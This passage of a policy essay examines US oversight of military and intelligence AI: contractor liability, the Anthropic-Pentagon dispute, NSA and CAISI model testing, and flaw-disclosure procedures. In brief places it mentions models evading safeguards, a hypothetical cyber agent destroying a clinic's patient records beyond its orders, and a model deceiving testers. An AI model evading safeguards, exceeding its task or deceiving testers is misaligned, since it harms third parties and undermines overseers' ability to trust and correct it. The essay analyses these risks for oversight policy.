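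Congress sometimes bars contractors from certain work after a scandal. Private interrogators worked at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees in 2003 and 2004. In 2009 Congress barred contractors from interrogating detainees in military custody unless the defence secretary grants a short waiver.

The rule fits AI awkwardly because it governs which people do the work. If an officer approves every target that a company's software proposes, a federal employee has formally made each decision. White House guidance from 2011 comes closer to the problem, warning agencies against letting contractors do so much that they effectively pre-empt officials' decisions. It was about consultants and their reports, but a model that ranks a thousand targets for an officer who has ten minutes to review them raises the same concern. An agency that took the warning seriously would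 record how often its officials reject the software's suggestions.

### Records that stay with the company

FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that data held by privately employed researchers were not agency records, even though the government had paid for the study and had a right to see the data. Congress later extended FOIA to records that a contractor stores on an agency's behalf. FOIA normally does not cover a developer's training records and internal test results unless the agency obtains copies.

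Even copies in the agency's files may be exempt from disclosure as confidential business information. Courts used to ask whether releasing such information would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now qualifies if the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most developers could easily say that of their evaluations. Agencies also have to give the company a chance to object before they release its material.

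An agency can avoid some of this by writing a better contract. Under the Energy Department's FOIA regulation, records that a contract makes government property are open to requesters even while the contractor holds them. Other agencies could put a similar clause covering logs and test results in their AI contracts.

### Employees and Congress

Federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation for reporting much the same kinds of wrongdoing as civil servants can. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO or a responsible manager at the company, but the law does not protect reports to the press. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the agency's inspector general and can sue the company if that fails.

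These protections exclude work for intelligence agencies. Since January 2018 a separate law has forbidden retaliation against intelligence contractors' staff who report through approved channels, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch. So an engineer who reports a fault in a model could sue their employer for retaliation if the customer was the VA, but not if it was the CIA.

Congress can also ask a company directly for information, which is useful when an agency is slow to answer. President Trump made that harder with an executive order on 20 November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the order tells contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must withhold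 any communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the president's claim to keep internal advice confidential. The order also applies to subcontractors. Companies that disobey risk losing their contracts and being suspended from future federal work, according to CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, and a contractor's files may well contain advice that it covers. But a company cannot easily challenge the claim when the government making it is also a customer that can end its business. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argued that contractors must choose between an existential risk to their business now and contempt proceedings later. If a committee asked a software supplier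 how a targeting system had performed in Iran, the White House would know about the request before the committee had an answer.

### When people can sue the contractor

People who can't sue the government can sometimes sue its contractor, and two Supreme Court rulings in 2026 made this somewhat easier.

The contractors' best-known defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and the co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water pressure. His father sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design fault under state law if it meets three conditions:

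- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers it knew of and the government did not.

A frontier model fits the first condition badly, because the Pentagon may specify the security of the system around a model but doesn't usually specify the training that shapes its behaviour. The third condition would matter a lot for AI, because developers run tests that their customers never see.

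The suit over Abu Ghraib, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, depended partly on who controlled a contractor's staff. Three Iraqi men sued CACI in 2008, saying that its interrogators had conspired with soldiers to abuse them. CACI denied responsibility and argued that the Army controlled its employees, who were in effect borrowed servants. A first jury failed to agree in 2024, and that November a second jury awarded the men $42 million in total. CACI appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. The men waited 16 years for a verdict, mostly because of repeated arguments about whether a court could hear the case.

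In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, injuring Specialist Winston Hencely, an American soldier who had confronted him. Hencely could not sue the Army because he was a soldier, so he sued Fluor. He claimed that it had let the attacker use bomb-making tools and walk around unsupervised after his shift, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. The Fourth Circuit blocked the suit because it arose from combat activities under military control. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor*. State-law claims can now proceed if the government neither required nor authorised the conduct, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026).

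*Hencely* did not resolve CACI's appeal, because the Abu Ghraib claims were based on a federal statute that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law.

In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), immigrants in a privately run detention centre challenged work policies that the company said the government had authorised. GEO relied on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), under which a contractor isn't liable for doing what the government validly told it to do, and wanted to appeal as soon as the trial judge rejected that defence. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that GEO had to wait for a final judgment, because *Yearsley* is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A contractor that loses this argument early must therefore keep handing over documents and preparing for trial. For an AI supplier, that could reveal more about a system than any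 public records request would.

Under both rulings, a contractor is better protected from liability the more closely it follows official instructions. If officials specify everything an AI system should do, the supplier can cite those instructions in its defense, and the victim is left to sue the government, which has immunities of its own.

### The Anthropic dispute

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

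In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

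On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic official's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to serve national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

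Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic received the formal designation letter on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

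Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same on 8 April, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of an army at war.

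### Two courts, two answers

Lin's final ruling on 27 August went against the government on nearly everything. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, but by the time of the ruling it no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked access to the deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

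In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges sided with the Pentagon. The second statute refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation under way abroad, and Katsas thought this left the Pentagon reasonably unsure whether the model would work when needed. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

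The courts also interpreted the dispute over the military operation differently. It began when an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude. Lin noted that nobody had identified any attempt to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", Law & Crime reported. Her colleagues had put more weight on how unpredictable AI is, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is unpredictable in this sense, including those the Pentagon bought instead, so that reasoning is hard to confine to Anthropic. The majority's narrower point, that Anthropic trains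 Claude to refuse some tasks, is stronger, though other developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and its request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The practical position has barely changed since MeriTalk described it in April. Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts, but other agencies can still buy Claude. Defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere.

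In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. By September it had moved nearly all its classified work off Anthropic's models, including everything on Maven. Vincent also reported that Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

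### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

In June 2026, NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. A company also cannot materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the new policy by blaming the previous one for dependence on single vendors that "left our warfighters exposed".

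The rule is meant to keep a commander from discovering during a battle that a supplier has switched off the software. But it also means that a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a deployed model must persuade the operator to stop using it.

It is less clear whether the memorandum forbids limits like Anthropic's. A buyer's promise not to do something gives the seller no power to prevent it. Training a model to refuse certain tasks comes closer to giving the seller that power, because the refusal happens inside the system. Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and the penalty supports that reading. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do so "for convenience", which usually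 means paying for work already done, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it owing money.

Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. A supplier's objections may therefore lead to a waiver or a cancelled contract without any congressional committee learning what the company was worried about.

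### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Supporters of a supplier's right to refuse argue that Congress and the courts are weak checks on classified work, while the developer knows how its model fails. Amodei's objections were partly technical, and it is useful for a government to hear from the people who built a system that it doesn't work well enough yet. Supporters also note that companies turn down customers all the time.

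The opposing case is about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the law, and no one elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor means no harm. Suppliers' values can also differ, and people who admire Anthropic's two limits might object if another company refused to let its model help enforce civil rights law.

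Both sides have a point, and much depends on when the company refuses. If it declines a contract, the government can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did within months. But a company that can cut off a system already in use has power over an operation, and it is hard to see why an elected government should accept that. Anthropic could refuse a contract for its classified models, but it could not cut them off once they were in use.

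This also makes its refusal a weak substitute for oversight. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to the terms, question anyone about it or impose any consequence except ending the relationship. The refusal was more effective as a warning, because it put the Pentagon's position, and later its internal emails, on the public record. In the same month as the lawsuits, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill covering the same two subjects. But few companies would take such a risk. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

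### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier that still controls the computers can withdraw services from a government, as Microsoft did with part of Israel's defence ministry in 2025. That August, *The Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

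No American agency, court or legislature ordered Microsoft to cut off services the unit was using. Microsoft acted faster than most overseers could, but it found the problem only because journalists reported it. In May it had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, though it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In the second review it relied on its own business records, because its privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's data. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved the data elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

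If the customer had been an American military unit that depended on the system, this would have been the kind of shutdown NSPM-11 is meant to prevent.

### What the government learns from its suppliers

Some of these disputes would be less likely if agencies and companies settled access to records, testing and permitted uses before work began. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued purchasing rules, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, to accompany its main AI rules. They tell agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, secure rights to their data and keep companies from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Like the main rules, they exclude national security systems.

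Agencies do not seem to be learning much from their own experience. GAO's April 2026 audit examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. None of the four required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, so an official who had negotiated good terms on testing or data rights had no regular way to pass them on. All four agreed to change their policies. The 13 cases cannot represent the whole government, but the four agencies include some of its most experienced AI buyers.

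The audit also found that vendors sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not said what they needed, which leaves little to judge the product against later. Some agencies used agreements outside the normal federal purchasing rules to develop more advanced systems. OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award in June 2025 was one such agreement. These agreements are faster and attract companies that dislike government paperwork, but many standard protections apply only if the two sides write them in.

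In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed making the largest suppliers report to the Pentagon. Their bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. Those companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any cases of models evading safeguards or acting without prompting. They would report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate.

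Under the bill, the operator would learn much more about the developer. Under California's rules, a company reports to a state office that isn't a customer. The bill would instead send the information to the Pentagon, which wants to keep using the model. None of the main provisions Vincent describes would add a duty for the Pentagon to share what it learned with the public. The bill would still fix a real problem, because a commander cannot account for a fault that only the supplier knows about.

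### The botnet case: a company's agent under military orders

Suppose Cyber Command installs a company's AI agent on its own classified network and orders it to clean the infected computers abroad. Cyber Command is the operator, and it owes Congress the same duties as if its own programmers had written the agent. An officer must give the order, because directing a military operation is a job for officials. The company's engineers may configure the agent and explain its test results, but they should not choose which computers it enters. Anthropic's two limits would not have stopped such a mission, since its terms allowed offensive cyber operations.

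If the agent wipes the foreign clinic's patient records, the clinic has a possible defendant, the developer, that it would not have if Cyber Command had used its own software. The developer would argue that it had only followed military instructions. Under *Hencely*, that argument would be weak if the order was to delete malware and leave everything else alone, because nobody required or authorised the deletion of medical records. If the developer had seen the agent make this mistake in its own tests and had not warned the government, it could not rely on *Boyle* either.

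The clinic would still have to find out that an American agent was responsible and persuade an American court to hear a claim about damage abroad. The best evidence would be the agent's log, which Cyber Command holds, and the government could intervene and claim the state secrets privilege. Hencely had an Army investigation that blamed Fluor, but the clinic would probably have nothing comparable.

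Suppose one of the developer's engineers discovers the fault during the operation. The company can't see the deployed agent or shut it down, so the engineer has to warn Cyber Command and hope it acts. The Senate bill would give the company seven days to make that report, but the agent might finish the operation in an afternoon.

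## Should an agency that uses AI models also test them?

Cyber Command would be less likely to discover a fault in the middle of an operation if another part of the government had tested the AI agent first. The NSA does some of that testing, but it also wants the most capable models for spying and hacking. It measures how dangerous those same models are, and its director decides which of them the government should ask to examine before release.

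An agency that both uses and tests AI models can have conflicting interests even if everyone involved is honest. If a tester finds that a model can break into a popular router, the flaw endangers millions of households but also gives the agency a way into foreign networks. Warning the manufacturer so that it can fix the flaw removes both the danger and the way in.

Encryption raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the NSA both breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected.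 On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but no immediate threat. The warning counts in the NSA's favour, but the companies' progress had been kept secret for months, and outsiders cannot check what the agency did with the information during that time.

### A civilian commission for the atom

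The United States faced a similar question in 1945, when the Army still ran the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a successor to the project with broad powers of secrecy and let military officers serve on it. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian alternative, which Congress passed as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. In January 1947 the AEC took over the laboratories, the factories and the bombs themselves.

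The armed forces would therefore have to ask a civilian agency for the weapons they might use. In 1948 they requested custody of the bombs, and President Truman refused. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he let the Air Force take nine nuclear cores. President Eisenhower gave the military many more weapons, since bombs in a distant depot would be of little use after a surprise attack. In 1967 President Johnson transferred the remaining finished weapons. Congress did not have to repeal anything, because the 1946 Act already let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

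Nuclear work remained largely secret under civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made most information about nuclear weapons and reactors secret from the moment anyone produced it. Doctors working for the nuclear programme had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and in April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo told staff to withhold any documents about experiments on humans that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

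### Promoting reactors and policing them

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It made the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging the new industry and for licensing its plants and protecting the public from them.

Critics blamed this dual role for a dispute over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so if a reactor loses its cooling water, the core can melt unless an emergency system floods it. In small-scale tests at the AEC's Idaho site in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The commission issued interim cooling rules, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged them.

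The hearings began in January 1972 and took up more than 100 days. Some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the rules. The division that paid for much of the safety research was also responsible for developing reactors, and its priority was a new type called the breeder. At the end of 1973 the commission tightened the rules, including the maximum temperature it allowed for the metal around the fuel. Larger tests later in the decade suggested that the cooling systems worked better than the small tests had implied. The critics may therefore have overestimated the danger, but they had good reason to distrust the commission's reassurances.

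Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors. Weapons and reactor research went to a separate agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The split solved only part of the problem. The Energy Department continued to oversee safety at its own weapons plants, and Congress did not create an outside safety board for them until 1988. That board can make recommendations but cannot shut a plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator.

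Nuclear energy is an imperfect guide to AI, since the government owned the bombs and private companies own the models. Still, the Atomic Energy Commission was always a civilian agency, and that alone did not make it independent or open. It mattered more whether the officials who judged safety also had a stake in the result, and whether anyone else could see their evidence.

### The civilian tester

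The Commerce Department's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. The Biden administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

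Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the centre in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that never reached the public, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The original agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that they did not require anyone to publish the results.

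Some of the centre's work is public. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions on work that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and they were right about half the time on average, with the best at roughly 67%. Even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. In November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked for public comment on draft methods for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user.

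CAISI also works with the agencies that use the models. Its taskforce on testing AI for national security includes the Pentagon, the NSA and the Energy Department, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

### The NSA's programme

The newer programme rests on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a secret set of tests of how well models can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold to become "covered frontier models". The director also heads Cyber Command, so the officer who decides which models are dangerous at hacking also runs the military's own hacking. NIST, whose staff had been testing models for nearly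 two years, has only a consulting role.

Companies can ask whether a model they are developing qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners" that the government helps choose, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not specify the form of access, which could be an account on the company's servers or a copy inside a government network. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about how they built and trained a model and what their own tests found.

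The agencies in the programme see the results. Developers and outside researchers get them "as appropriate". The order does not require a report to Congress or the public.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are outside the programme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In July, however, CAISI and its British counterpart published an assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

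The NSA wants to use AI models as well as test them. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and intended to use it, Defense One reported. Kosiba did not say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model. *The New York Times* had reported that the agency was already trying out Mythos on American military networks and evaluating whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. In September, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the agency's cybersecurity chief as saying that work that took days or weeks would go much faster. Kosiba promised that a human would always check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. That check would address unlawful surveillance, but it would not resolve the conflict between using a model and judging it.

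### How voluntary the testing is

The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, and David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes critics of the order, including Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. Koopman pointed out that a company can decline to join the program but cannot refuse the "covered" label, or see or contest the test that decides it.

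The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued that companies know they may face legal and financial trouble if they go ahead without the government's approval. They have seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the administration then make the company suspend access to one of its most capable models. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of that second dispute, Defense One reported.

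VandeHei goes further, reporting that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". His article doesn't name the models or his sources, so the claim is hard to test. If he is right, the government is imposing in practice what the order says it may not require, without the written reasons or the right to go to court that a licensing law would normally provide. Some of those decisions may have prevented serious harm, but outsiders cannot tell which ones.

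### A spy chief in charge of AI policy

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The task force will handle how the government deals with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice.

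Clayton has a good deal of relevant experience, first as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose things they would prefer not to, and later as the federal prosecutor for Manhattan. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found mostly positive reviews in Washington two weeks after the appointment. One supporter called Clayton "hyper-competent and a problem-solver", and the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Because the Senate has confirmed Clayton, committees can summon the intelligence chief more easily than an adviser who works only for the White House.

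Critics quoted in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* said the task force "isn't the answer". A more specific objection is to the job itself, whoever holds it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that Clayton, the head of American intelligence, now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Most of the groups Clayton is supposed to consult have no security clearances. The agencies Clayton coordinates want the AI companies' best models, and those companies want government contracts. If a safety concern would delay a model the NSA is waiting for, Clayton hears from both sides but has a formal responsibility only to the NSA.

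### What each tester does well

The NSA has advantages as a tester. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. That is probably too strong, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but few civilian offices know how foreign intelligence services break into networks. A tester without a security clearance can test a model on textbook techniques, but only someone who knows the government's secret defences can judge whether the model could defeat them.

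Using a model is also a good way to find its faults, which is how OpenAI's staff found some in GPT-6 Astra. Analysts who depend on a model every day have good reason to want it to be reliable.

The NSA is less well placed to act on a danger that is also useful to it, or to explain its decisions to the public. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz (2026) assess the wider move of testing from NIST to the national security agencies. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, supports the approach but warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. He wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust this White House to keep its promises.

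Civilian testers can publish their work, which lets outside researchers build on it or find mistakes in it, and they can consult experts who would never get a clearance. CAISI doesn't spy on anyone, so it gains nothing by keeping a flaw in a router secret. Republican Senator Ted Budd made many of these points in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but wanted it to work with CAISI, and wanted CAISI's research to be public where possible. He cited CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

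Budd wrote because officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the government put the new order into effect. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the pause in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the next month, so the pause was either short or did not apply to Chinese models. Either way, a body that cannot publish without permission loses its main advantage over the NSA. The centre has also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, leaving NIST's director to fill in.

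CAISI also has a milder version of the AEC's double duty. Officially, it is NIST's main point of contact for the industry, and its mission includes "harnessing" commercial AI as well as securing it. In 2025 Scale, its partner on the chemistry test, sold a 49% stake to Meta, which trains frontier models. This doesn't mean the tests are unsound, but the public has to trust whoever wrote the chemistry test, because its questions are kept secret to prevent developers from training on them.

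NIST has also found it hard to be independent of the NSA. In 2006 NIST, a civilian agency, approved a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The NSA, which wanted to be able to read encrypted traffic, had helped write it. In 2007 researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose certain values in the method could have a hidden way to predict its output. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the method and withdrew it in 2014.

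One compromise is to keep the NSA's tests but have someone else check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and cannot easily take money from AI companies. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres would be a real improvement on having no check, but several depend largely on contracts from the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the government than of the companies. An assessor who also reported to Congress would avoid some of this problem. The outside auditors whom companies are hiring under the White House Accord can't do this job, because they check the companies'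 controls, not the government's judgements.

Proposals for a new AI department or a national AI project would have to address the same question, since either body could end up building, buying and evaluating models at once.

### A process for deciding which flaws to reveal

The government already has a procedure for one version of this conflict. When an agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can either tell the maker, so the flaw can be fixed, or keep it secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, is meant to take that choice away from the agency that found the flaw.

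The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, then weigh how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it would be for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies if the secret came out. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a clear, overriding reason for secrecy. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year the members review the flaws they have kept secret.

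The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, reportedly more than five, before its hacking tools leaked. It warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, but criminals and governments could still attack anyone who had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used the flaw to lock computers around the world and forced British hospitals to turn patients away.

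The process only partly addresses AI testing. It handles a modest number of flaws, while Mythos can find thousands. The first public count listed 39 disclosures for 2023, ten of them flaws that the government had reviewed in earlier years, and omitted the number it was still keeping. Executive Order 14409 sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate fixes, but it does not specify how the clearinghouse relates to the older process or whether the NSA must send it the flaws its own tests uncover. The charter also allows exceptions where a private partner's non-disclosure agreement applies, and companies hand over their models under such agreements.

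The larger gap is that the government's process for disclosing software flaws doesn't cover dangerous abilities in AI models. If the NSA learns that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, or that it deceives its testers, there is no bug to report to a manufacturer and no board on which Commerce can argue for telling the public. A board like the one for software flaws could review test results, with the same presumption in favour of disclosure, and publish how often it chose secrecy. The NSA would probably still win some arguments, but it would have to make its case to other agencies.

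### The botnet case: a flaw found in testing

Suppose the NSA tests the AI agent before anyone uses it against the botnet. The agent easily gets into the infected routers through a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. The NSA recognises that a foreign ministry uses the same model of router in its offices.

Under the disclosure process, the NSA should submit the flaw. Homeland Security would probably want the manufacturer to fix it, since hospitals and small firms use the routers too. If the board agrees, the ministry's routers will eventually get the fix as well. If it votes for secrecy, the agent can still remove the malware, but every router will be as easy to enter as before, and the criminals will only have to find the way in again. The owners would not know that the government had cleaned their machines and left the flaw in place.

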